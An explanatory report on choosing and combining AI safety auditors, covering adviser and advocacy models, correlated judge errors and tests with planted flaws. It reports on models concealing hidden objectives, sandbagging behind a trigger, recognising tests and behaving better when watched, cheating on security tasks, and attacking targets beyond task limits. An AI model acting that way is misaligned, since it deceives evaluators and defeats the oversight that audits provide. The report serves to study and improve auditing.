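Hiring another auditor to protect against misreporting can make matters worse, as Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) show in *The Choice of Political Advisors*.

In their model, a leader must choose a number as close as possible to an unknown quantity between 0 and 1. The leader has one piece of yes-or-no evidence and can pay to consult one or two advisers, who each have another piece. Each adviser has a bias, meaning they want a number that is too high or too low by a fixed amount. One adviser, the loyalist, has a small bias but less reliable evidence than the leader. The other, the expert, has evidence as good as the leader's but a larger bias. The leader knows both biases but can't check the advisers' messages, which they send at the same time.

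The expert tells the truth if a lie would move the decision too far. Suppose the leader is deciding how tightly to restrict a new model, and the expert wants the restrictions to be 0.11 looser than the leader does. If the leader consults only the expert, a false report loosens the restrictions by 0.25, which is 0.14 more than the expert wants. A true report leaves them 0.11 tighter than the expert wants, so the expert prefers to tell the truth. In general, an adviser is honest as long as a lie would move the decision by more than twice the adviser's bias.

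Now suppose the leader also consults an honest loyalist whose evidence is equally good. Each report now has less influence on the decision, so a lie by the expert moves it by only 0.20. Honesty would leave the decision 0.11 short of what the expert wants, while lying would push it only 0.09 past, so the expert lies. The leader anticipates this, ignores the expert, and ends up no better informed than with the expert alone. If the loyalist's evidence is less reliable than the expert's, as the model normally assumes, the leader ends up worse informed.

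As the expert's bias grows, the leader's best choice therefore changes twice. If both advisers' biases are small, the leader should consult both, provided the fees are low enough. If the expert's bias is somewhat larger, the leader should drop the loyalist to keep the expert honest. Once the expert's bias passes 0.125, the expert would lie even when consulted alone, so the leader should go back to the loyalist. Migrow and colleagues find the same pattern when the loyalist's evidence is reliable but partly duplicates the leader's. If the leader isn't sure how biased the expert is, a higher chance that the expert is loyal can make it worth consulting both.

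Part of this applies to auditors. An auditor sees evidence that the buyer can't, and may want a different decision from the one the buyer would want, because of a tie to the developer or a belief that AI development should slow down. The buyer often has some idea which decision the auditor prefers.

Other assumptions of the model fit auditing badly. Its advisers offer only words, while an auditor can hand over test logs for others to check. The advisers also have no reputation to lose, and Migrow and colleagues suspect that reputation and the chance to compare reports would make a second adviser helpful. Overshooting also matters only if the decision has degrees, such as how many users get access or how many restrictions apply. If the only choice is to release or delay, an auditor who wants a release no matter what doesn't risk overshooting and may lie even when working alone. The model is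 therefore a reason to be careful about adding an auditor whose verdict will dilute a better one, but not a reason to avoid second opinions in general.

Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021), in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about advice that can't be checked. In their model, two experts share a goal that differs from the decision-maker's, and both can choose to look at the same evidence. If their reports then conflict, the decision-maker knows that someone has lied. The decision-maker can't tell which expert lied, but can respond with an action that leaves either of them worse off than the truth would have. Each expert is therefore willing to be honest as long as the other is.

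The experts in this model also choose what to investigate. They report the results honestly, but they choose whatever is most likely to produce the decision they want, so a buyer who lets its auditors design the tests could get honest reports of tests chosen to favor one decision. The method also fails if the experts look at unrelated evidence, because their reports can then differ without either of them lying. Auditors who examine the same evidence can expose each other's lies, but they are also more likely to make the same honest mistakes.

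### Combining the verdicts

When the buyer trusts its auditors to report honestly, the value of a second auditor depends on what the buyer does if the two disagree. Suppose both have A's error rates and make their mistakes independently. The buyer could release the model only if both support the claim, or release it if at least one does. With a third auditor, the buyer could follow the majority.

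| Rule for release | False-assurance rate | False-alarm rate | Value at a 20% prior | Value at a 5% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor supports | 10% | 10% | 5.2 | 3.55 |
| Both of two support | 1% | 19% | 6.28 | 3.15 |
| Either of two supports | 19% | 1% | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| At least two of three support | 2.8% | 2.8% | 7.22 | 4.59 |
| All three support | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.81 | 2.42 |

Two balanced auditors act like one strict auditor if both must support the claim, and like one lenient auditor if support from either is enough. The strict combination is better than B because both of its error rates are lower. The wrong rule can make two auditors worth less than one. At a prior of 20%, accepting support from either lowers the value from 5.2 with one auditor to 4.12 with two. At a prior of 5%, requiring support from both lowers it from 3.55 to 3.15.

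When two equally good, balanced auditors disagree, their findings cancel out and the probability stays at the prior. The buyer should then do what it would have done without an audit, which is to delay at a prior of 20% and release at 5%. Demanding unanimity from three auditors is worse than demanding it from two, because the third veto adds false alarms and there are few false assurances left to prevent.

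At a prior of 20%, the second auditor adds 1.08 to the value of the first, so it is worth hiring only if its fee is below that amount. The buyer can save money by waiting for the first verdict before hiring the second auditor. If the buyer requires both auditors' support, it needs the second only for the 74% of claims that the first supports.

Pairing a strict auditor (B) with a lenient one (C) adds little here. At a prior of 20%, the two together are worth 5.78 if their errors are independent, only 0.18 more than B alone. The decision-maker will delay whenever B rejects the claim, so C can change the decision only when B supports a claim that C rejects, which happens with fewer than one claim in a hundred.

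### When auditors make the same mistakes

All of these figures assume that the auditors make mistakes independently of each other. Suppose instead that the second auditor misses half of the false claims that the first one misses, while their false alarms remain independent. Requiring both to support the claim is then worth 5.48 at a prior of 20%, down from 6.28. If all their errors coincide, the value is 5.2, the same as for a single auditor.

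A buyer who requires two auditors to support a claim can do worse than with one. This happens when the second auditor misses more than about 64% of the false claims that the first one misses and also raises false alarms of its own. The added delay then does more harm than the second auditor prevents. Overlapping false alarms do less damage under this rule, because two auditors who wrongly reject the same claim cause only one needless delay.

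Experiments with AI judges show how large the overlap can be. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of short texts relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the panel supplied as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel did not outperform its best member by more than chance could explain.

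When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Item difficulty explained only a small part of this gap, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped.

Kohli used a standard formula for the effective number of judges:

Effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. With a correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's main test, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent votes.

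Choosing better judges doesn't solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) made ten judges by prompting each of five smaller models in two ways. The ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across all the leading models in the study, judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as that among three versions of Google's Gemini. In the running example, the correlation is similar, at 0.44, when a second auditor misses half of what the first one misses.

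*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) also found overlapping failures in a smaller test of models from six companies, although the size of the overlap changed with the scoring method. All of these experiments tested AI models on set questions, so their figures can't simply be applied to organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. They are most relevant to auditors who use AI models to grade test results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an AI judge tends to mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer, and so overrates weaker models, especially those from its own provider. An auditor should therefore be wary of grading a developer's model with another model from that developer.

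Human auditors can share mistakes for similar reasons, such as using the same tools. The UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, Inspect, has a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made tests, and the institute lists a wide range of organisations that use the framework. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* announced that the company would drop its own framework and build all its new tests on Inspect. Sharing a tool saves work, and a widely used tool probably has fewer faults than one that a small team maintains alone, but any remaining fault could affect several auditors at once. Auditors could also make the same mistake if they use a popular test that the model has already seen in training, or if the model recognises tests in general and behaves better during them.

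Shared access can have the same effect. The assessors working within OpenAI, for example, would all miss a problem that staff had discussed only in the internal chat, which none of them can read. If a developer gives every auditor an outdated version of a model or the same incomplete set of documents, a dozen auditors could reach favourable verdicts because they all lacked the same information.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading these weaknesses by rating the independence of the people responsible for an audit, the technology they rely on and their evidence. The audit's overall rating is the lowest of the three. The paper also borrows the beta-factor model, which engineers use for backup equipment. In this model, a fixed share of failures, called beta, has a common cause that disables every unit at once. If half of A's false assurances came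 from such a cause, adding more auditors like A could not bring the false-assurance rate below 5%.

A buyer should therefore choose a second auditor that differs from the first, and can also give the two different things to test. At a prior of 20%, one auditor like B is worth nothing, and so are two whose tests cover the same half of the ways the claim could be false. If the two test different halves and the buyer requires both to support the claim, together they are worth 4.2.

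A panel needs accurate auditors as well as different ones. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared very few errors with smaller ones, and that adding five smaller models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective number of judges. Yet on one of the two sets of questions, a majority vote of all eleven was slightly less accurate than a vote of three leading models. When auditors differ widely in quality, the buyer should weigh each verdict by that auditor's error rates instead of counting votes.

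### Setting auditors against each other

Another option is to ask one auditor to argue for the claim and another to argue against it, as lawyers do in court. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, gave the best-known economic argument for this. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, explain that argument clearly and add an important complication.

The argument starts from the difficulty of paying for effort that nobody can observe. A decision-maker can tie pay to the final decision, but often can't tie it to how hard someone searched or how good their evidence was. Suppose one investigator has to look for reasons both for and against a change, and earns a reward if the decision moves away from the status quo. After finding evidence on one side, the investigator has an incentive to stop, because evidence on the other side would cancel it out and forfeit the reward.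 Paying for the status quo as well doesn't help, because the investigator could then collect the money without searching.

With two advocates, each earns a reward only if the decision goes their way. Suppose each has time for one search, which costs 1 and has an even chance of finding evidence. An advocate wins by finding something when the other side finds nothing, which happens a quarter of the time, so a reward of 4 just covers the cost of searching. Both sides then have a reason to look, and the decision-maker hears the case for and against without overpaying.

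But real searches take time. If one advocate finds evidence early, the other can no longer win outright and can only return the decision to the status quo. To keep that advocate searching, the decision-maker has to pay when the status quo is the outcome too, which sometimes rewards advocates who have done nothing. Beniers and colleagues show that it is cheaper to let one side search first and then set the other side's reward according to what the first has found. However, this makes the decision slower or the search less thorough.

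AI audits already have part of this structure. The developer is an advocate for release and makes its case first, often at length. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, it looked for weaknesses in a case that Anthropic had already made. A regulator that delays release by default could save money by following the same order, because it would need to hire a critic only if the developer's case was strong enough to justify release.

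Taking the idea further would mean paying an auditor more for a rejection, but auditing fits the theory's assumptions poorly. The theory assumes that advocates can't forge evidence, and Beniers and colleagues also assume they can't hide it. An auditor who earns more by rejecting claims could run a hundred tests and report only the three that went badly. The developer also controls access to the AI model, so the two sides don't have an equal chance of finding evidence. And a decision-maker who lacks the expertise to judge the arguments may side with the better advocate.

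Choosing a critic for its convictions instead of paying it for rejections has a similar drawback. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, find that an adviser who disagrees more strongly with the decision-maker works harder to gather information but reveals less of it. A buyer who hires a committed critic should therefore ask for the full record of its tests, including those the model passed. If a critic with good access and a strong reason to find faults hands over that record and still supports the claim, its support is stronger evidence than a friendly auditor's, for the reason Calvert gave.

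## Estimating how often a candidate auditor is wrong

The calculations so far treat each auditor's error rates as known, but a buyer will rarely find such figures for a real auditor. One reason is that auditors seldom assess claims that are known to be false. To show that its false-assurance rate is below 2%, an auditor would have to catch about 149 false claims in a row. If 20% of claims are false, it would have to judge about 745 claims to encounter that many. Even METR has completed far fewer reviews and tests over the past year.

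It is also often hard to learn whether an audited claim was true. When an auditor supports a claim and nothing goes wrong, the claim may be true, or nobody may yet have tried what it rules out. When an auditor rejects a claim, the developer may change the model, and then nobody learns whether the original claim was true. A model may also behave well only during tests. NPR quotes Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warning that evaluators are losing the ability to study models that believe nobody is watching.

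A buyer can avoid some of these problems by testing the auditor on models with known flaws. The buyer can also compare the auditor's verdicts with those of other auditors, or with what happened later, but those comparisons are much harder to interpret.

### Tests with planted flaws

Researchers can train a model to have a particular flaw, give it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is, and see whether they find it. An auditor's miss rate, the share of planted flaws it fails to find, is a proxy for its false-assurance rate.

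In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in the system that scores its answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Teams of people then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

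Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, for example, and another makes up citations about AI safety. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it, and all received further training not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

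The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best additional tool, which used another AI model to write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. How the researchers had trained the models mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, success ranged from 22.2% on the hardest type of model to 51.3% on the easiest. Some tools did harm. When the researchers altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued false leads.

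Every model in *AuditBench* has a flaw, so an auditor could score perfectly by suspecting every model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included harmless models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three were harmless, but two of them had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages while reasoning.

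A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which of the five models were sandbagging, and judged only one correctly. It flagged all three harmless models and missed a sandbagger called Cedar, which it described as "the only model that should be deployed". The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored Cedar's hidden ability and exposed it as a sandbagger, but the team still judged only two of the five correctly. Harmless models sometimes improved after the same training, so improvement alone didn't prove sandbagging.

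Taylor and colleagues warn that results from one team and so few models can't provide reliable error rates. But the game shows that skilled people with generous access can make both kinds of error at once. A buyer shouldn't assume that an auditor who raises many false alarms will at least catch the dangerous models.

### How many flaws an auditor has to catch

Suppose an auditor catches all 20 of the flaws in a test. An auditor with a true miss rate of 14% would do equally well about one time in twenty, so the result can't rule out a miss rate of 14% at 95% confidence. In general, after n catches and no misses:

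Highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is roughly 3 divided by n for large tests. The next table gives the result for several test sizes, along with the chance that each auditor in the running example would catch every flaw. The table assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones, so A misses 10% of them, B 2% and C 40%.

| Flaws in the test, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate | Chance that A catches all | Chance that B catches all | Chance that C catches all |
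|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% | 90% | 8% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% | 82% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% | 67% | Below 0.01% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.2% | 30% | Almost 0 |
| 149 | 2% | Almost 0 | 5% | Almost 0 |

Even ten flaws would almost certainly expose C. Telling A from B is harder, since A has a 12% chance of a perfect score on 20 flaws and B has a 33% chance of missing at least one. A buyer who insisted on 149 catches without a miss would reject B itself 95% of the time. If the buyer allowed one miss, the test would need 236 flaws.

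A buyer comparing auditors needs a good average estimate of the false-assurance rate rather than the worst plausible figure, because the expected loss rises in proportion to that rate. A simple method from the mathematician Laplace is to add one imaginary miss and one imaginary catch to the record. An auditor that caught 20 out of 20 would then have an estimated miss rate of 1 in 22, or 4.5%. If it also had B's false-alarm rate of 25%, its decision value at a prior of 20% would be about 5.1. Even with a miss rate of 14%, its decision value would be 3.2.

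Measuring the false-alarm rate requires a separate test on clean models, and the same arithmetic applies. An auditor who correctly clears all ten clean models could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 26%, about the same as B's.

Repeating a test on the same flaw adds less information than testing a new one. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, which gives a good measure of its consistency. But their collection contains only 14 behaviours, and an auditor who found all 14 could still miss up to 19% of others like them. The four teams in the 2025 study all investigated the same flaw, so their result is weak evidence of how often they would find a different one.

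### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones because researchers usually create them with short training on one narrow subject, which can leave obvious traces inside the model. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with 61 small models. They used seven training methods to give the models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often, and then looked for the quirks with tools that examine a model's internal activity.

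The tools' success depended heavily on the training method. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's original training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. They were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. The study suggests that success on a single type of planted flaw is weak evidence, though it doesn't show how a whole audit would perform on a large model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also cautions that tools that help with planted behaviours may not help with natural ones.

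Auditors in these tests also have an advantage over real auditors, because they know someone has probably planted something. *AuditBench* even told its agent to find the hidden behaviour.

In other ways, planted flaws may be harder to find than those that arise naturally. Taylor and colleagues point out that their first team was trying to fool the second, as a malicious developer might, while accidental flaws may be less well hidden. Their models had also learned to underperform without reasoning about it, whereas a model that decided for itself to sandbag might reveal its plan in its chain of thought.

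A model may not reliably show the flaw planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the *AuditBench* models before using them, and only seven displayed their stated behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it and clearly more often than an unmodified model. An auditor who reports nothing wrong with one of the other six may be right, but a careless test would count that as a miss. A buyer should therefore ask for proof that each flaw appears when triggered. The buyer should also ask for flaws of several kinds, made in several ways.

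The same approach could work for auditors who review documents instead of testing models. A buyer could insert errors into a developer's safety argument, such as an unsupported assumption or a survey too small to justify its conclusion, and count how many the auditor notices.

### Agreement between auditors

Comparing the verdicts of auditors who have examined the same model takes less work than planting flaws. When two auditors disagree about whether a claim is true, one of them must be wrong, so if they disagree on 20% of claims, their overall error rates must add up to at least 20%. Agreement is much less informative because both may be wrong.

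High agreement can even be a sign of a bad auditor. If 20% of claims are false and auditors make their mistakes independently, two auditors with C's error rates would agree on 89% of claims, while two with B's would agree on only 69%. The lenient pair agrees more often because most claims are true and both auditors approve nearly all the true ones, yet each of them misses 40% of the false claims.

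This problem affects real ratings too. In *Same Outcome, Different Evidence* (2026), two people independently marked 105 responses from the model Qwen3-Max and agreed on 80% of them. But one found the behaviour in question in 24.8% of the responses and the other in only 6.7%, and at those rates they would agree about 72% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.29.

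Agreement depends greatly on what the raters are judging. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses to people with mental health problems, and only about 27% of the variation in individual ratings reflected real differences between the responses. The experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes items, because they held different views about what an AI system should do. By contrast, in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), three AI judges rated only whether a response fulfilled a particular harmful request, and each pair gave identical ratings more than 96% of the time. When auditors disagree, the developer may need to make its safety claim more precise before anyone can tell which auditor was wrong.

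Comparing raters can still show which ones are stricter. In the study of an AI job interviewer, Zhang and Esposito found that two reviewers' scores for the same batches of interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter reviewer joined partway through, the raw scores appeared to level off even though the interviewer was improving. A buyer could be misled in the same way by comparing one auditor's verdict on last year's model with another's verdict on this year's. But overlapping reviews can show only that one auditor is stricter than the other, not which is closer to the truth.

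Auditors who agree may also share a mistake, as the panels of AI judges often did. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* cites a classic software engineering experiment in which 27 versions of a program, written separately to the same specification, failed together far more often than chance would explain.

### Past verdicts and later incidents

Checking old verdicts against later events tests an auditor on real models and real claims, but a few years of verdicts provide very little evidence. Suppose an auditor has supported ten claims, and every false claim leads to a public incident. At a prior of 20%, an auditor like C would have a 38% chance of a record with no incidents, compared with 76% for one like A. If only half of the false claims lead to a public incident, C's chance rises to 63%.

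Incidents also expose only false assurances. When a developer holds back a model because of a false alarm, there is no deployment record to show that the model was safe, so judging auditors by incidents makes strict ones look better than they are.

Even a serious incident may not contradict an auditor's verdict. In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing were involved in a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI paused some development for two weeks as a result. The breach happened during testing, so it would not contradict an auditor's approval of the safeguards for public users. The buyer has to compare each incident with the exact claim the auditor supported.

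Published corrections are another source of evidence. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI corrected one of SecureBio's results for GPT-6 Astra in October 2026, lowering the model's score on a biology test from 61.6% to 59.2%. In the original test, Astra could search the web and the models it was compared with could not. One correction is weak evidence against an auditor, since an auditor with no corrections may have had nobody checking its work.

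### Errors that make a model look too safe

Direct evidence about an auditor's error rates is scarce, so the buyer should also look at how the auditor works. Some weaknesses mostly cause false assurances and others mostly cause false alarms. Financial ties can also bias a verdict, but even an independent auditor can make the following mistakes.

Weak elicitation means failing to bring out what a model can or will do. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), an AI auditor built realistic situations in which a coding agent might overstep its instructions. Sometimes the coding agent never had an opportunity to misbehave, and an auditor who counts such a run as good behaviour will overestimate the model's safety. Auditors may also fail to use tools that could help. In two-thirds of the *AuditBench* runs that offered one simple technique, the auditing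 agent never tried it.

Having little time to test a model makes weak elicitation more likely. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. When SecureBio had only a few days to test Astra, it reduced the scope of its assessment. A large enough cut in scope can make even an auditor like B worthless, as in the running example.

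Lack of time can also cause false alarms. The second team in the sandbagging game ran out of time to train one of the harmless models, and later analysis suggested that training would probably have cleared it. More time would probably also have let the team catch the sandbagger it still missed.

Models that recognise tests are a more fundamental problem. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, compare them to the diesel cars that Volkswagen programmed to reduce their emissions during official tests. In their example, a coding assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned assistant always writes secure code, while a misaligned one inserts a security flaw in 1% of tasks at random. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the probability that it is misaligned falls from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000.

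But suppose there is even a 1% chance that a misaligned assistant would recognise every test and behave perfectly. After 1,000 passes, the probability that the assistant is misaligned would be about 1 in 100, more than 200 times higher. Running more tests of the same kind would hardly reduce that probability. The auditor would need evidence that the assistant can't tell the tests from real use, or evidence that doesn't depend on how it behaves in tests.

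With recent models, it is harder to rule out that a model behaved differently because it recognised the auditor or the test. In August 2026, Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. Answers tended to be more cautious when the requester appeared to be AI company staff, though the average effect was small. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the person, while newer ones no longer do. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

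The UK AI Security Institute has found a broader decline. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to set out how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. The institute has since tracked the properties that let people catch an AI agent doing something undesirable, and its December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, finds that many of them are weakening in new models, some faster than the institute expected. An auditor's miss rate on last year's models may therefore understate its miss rate on the next one.

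### Errors that make a model look too dangerous

Unrealistic test scenarios can provoke behaviour that real users would never see. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied Petri, a popular tool in which one AI model (the auditor) invents a scenario, a second responds to it and others grade the result. They looked for reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. When the auditor had no extra material, two of the four pairings of auditor and tested model gave average scores of 4.8 and 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 10. Giving the auditor a real codebase as inspiration made these scenarios more realistic and reduced the scores to 1.3 and 1.8.

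The original scenarios may have been causing false alarms, or the codebase may have made the lower scores misleading by limiting the auditor's freedom to invent a revealing situation. Nobody can tell which without a known right answer. In one pairing, the score also rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor received records of the tested model's behaviour on a related benchmark. Most of that increase remained when the auditor saw only a summary of the benchmark. A buyer should therefore ask to see how a verdict changes when the auditor makes other reasonable choices about the set-up.

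Vague instructions can have a similar effect. The UK institute tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack outside targets during simulated security work, and the model completed an attack in 29.2% of runs. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, the rate fell substantially when testers told the model that anything not listed was off limits. Astra had often recognised the original task's limits and ignored them, so misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the high rate. Whether the 29.2% result is a false alarm depends on whether the safety claim assumes users will give such explicit instructions.

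Cheating can also make a model seem more capable than it is. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes tests in which five leading models had to find hidden strings by solving security problems. The models broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, for example by searching for the answers online. An auditor who counted these runs as genuine successes would overstate the models' hacking skills, although the cheating might be worrying for other reasons.

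Over-sensitive graders also cause false alarms, sometimes by design. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark that uses several AI models to grade chatbots' responses to dangerous requests. Its designers prioritized catching unsafe responses, so the grader wrongly marks many safe ones as unsafe. Most of the benchmark's grades compare a chatbot with reference systems judged by the same grader, which cancels out much of the bias. But the top grade requires fewer than 0.1% of responses to be unsafe, so an over-sensitive grader could keep a deserving system from earning it.

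Graders can also be too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the share of a model's responses rated appropriate varied by up to about 20 percentage points depending on which AI judged them. GPT-5.5 moved from third place to second when it was the only judge of its own answers.

A model's confession also doesn't prove that it has a flaw. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that an ordinary version of Meta's Llama 3.3 model, when asked 22 yes-or-no questions about its objectives and training, gave false confessions on four of them, including a claim to have a hidden objective. An auditor should put the same questions to a model it knows doesn't have the flaw before treating the audited model's answers as evidence.

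### What to ask, and what to assume without a record

A buyer can learn a good deal from asking a candidate auditor the following questions:

- How many different planted flaws have you looked for, how many did you miss, and who planted them?
- How many clean models were in those tests, and how many did you flag?
- How recent were the models, and how closely did the flaws resemble the ways this claim could be false?
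- How do you check that a model had a chance to misbehave, and that it didn't recognise the test?
- How much do your results change with a different grader or a different set-up?
- How much time and access did you have when you built up this record, and will you have as much this time?
- Which of your past findings have you corrected, and could another team repeat your tests from your records?

The buyer should also ask who will do the work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Few auditors are that large. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations that lack some of the necessary expertise could use subcontractors or work together.

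If the candidate has no record, Laplace's method estimates both error rates at 50%, which makes its verdict no more informative than a coin toss. That may be too pessimistic about an experienced team, but published results don't justify much more confidence. The *AuditBench* agent missed 42% of flaws even with its best tool. At a prior of 20%, an auditor that misses more than 40% of false claims has no decision value, even if it never raises a false alarm. A specialist organisation may well do better than an agent running a small model, but it should have to show this before anyone relies on its approval to release a model.

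An untested auditor can still be useful to a decision-maker who would otherwise release the model. At a 5% prior that the claim is false, an auditor who misses 42% of false claims has some value if its false-alarm rate is below about 31%. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it would be worth 1.95. Its rejections may also come with evidence that others can check, such as a log of the model giving help that the developer claimed it would refuse. The buyer can act on that log even if it knows nothing about the auditor's past performance.

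## Which auditor a developer picks when it is free to choose

A developer choosing its own auditor has to weigh its chance of a favourable verdict against how much that verdict will persuade other people. Suppose the developer in the running example knows its claim is true, but outsiders think there is a 20% chance that it is false. The lenient auditor C would support the claim 99% of the time, the balanced auditor A 90% and the strict auditor B only 75%. But outsiders would still see a 9.17% chance that the claim is false if C supported it, compared with 0.66% if B did.

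### Why a firm might want the toughest test or the softest

*The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer* (Gill and Sgroi, 2011) analyses this trade-off for a firm with no competitors that is about to launch a product. The firm knows whether the product is good or bad but can't prove it. Buyers start with some belief about its quality, and each may also have private information, such as experience of a similar product. Before the launch, the firm can put the product through a public pass-or-fail test. Everyone knows how tough the test is, and the firm sets its price after seeing the result.

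A tougher test passes fewer products, both good and bad. Its expertise, the gap between a good product's chance of passing and a bad product's, stays the same. If the gap is 60 percentage points, the softest possible test passes every good product and 40% of bad ones, and the toughest passes 60% of good products and no bad ones.

To see what the firm gains from each, suppose a good product is worth 100 to every buyer and a bad one is worth nothing. If buyers have no private information, each will pay 100 times the probability that the product is good. The table shows the average revenue per buyer for a firm with a good product.

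| Test | Good products that pass | Bad products that pass | Revenue if buyers start at 20% likely to be good | Revenue if buyers start at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20 | 80 |
| Softest | 100% | 40% | 38.5 | 90.9 |
| Middling | 80% | 20% | 41.2 | 85.3 |
| Toughest | 60% | 0% | 63.6 | 84.6 |

If buyers are pessimistic, the toughest test is best for the firm. A pass proves that the product is good, so the price rises to 100. The firm fails 40% of the time, but it can then still sell by cutting the price to about 9. If buyers are optimistic, a pass can't raise the price much, so the firm prefers the softest test, which a good product never fails.

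Gill and Sgroi prove that a firm will choose either the toughest or the softest test available, whatever the level of expertise and even if it has only a few tests to choose from. As a test gets tougher, a good product's chance of passing falls at a steady rate, but the price it can charge after a pass rises at an increasing rate. A good product is 2.5 times as likely as a bad one to pass the softest test and four times as likely to pass the middling one, while only good products pass the toughest. Profit is therefore convex in toughness, meaning that its graph curves upwards, so it is highest at one of the two ends.

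When buyers have little information of their own, the firm picks the toughest test if buyers think the product is more likely to be bad than good, and the softest if they think the opposite. When buyers have very good information, the firm picks the softest test, because buyers will already think well of a good product. Gill and Sgroi illustrate this with two Microsoft launches. An early preview of Windows 7, a familiar kind of product, came from a blogger known for favouring the company. For the PC version of the game Halo, which a different studio had converted, Microsoft invited a review site that had called the original overrated. Both cases fit the theory but don't test it, because Gill and Sgroi chose them as illustrations.

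In this theory, buyers learn only from the result of a test, not from a firm's choice of a tough one. A firm with a bad product chooses whatever test a firm with a good one would choose, because any other choice would give it away. Every firm also takes a test, because refusing would look like admitting that its product is bad.

### Why safety audits favour lenient auditors

Even if Gill and Sgroi's theory applied exactly to AI, it would predict that the developer in the running example would want the most lenient auditor, because outsiders already think its claim is 80% likely to be true. But at that prior, the strict auditor B is the best of the three for the decision-maker. The developer would want a strict auditor only if outsiders thought the claim was probably false, or if their beliefs mattered in some way that the theory leaves out.

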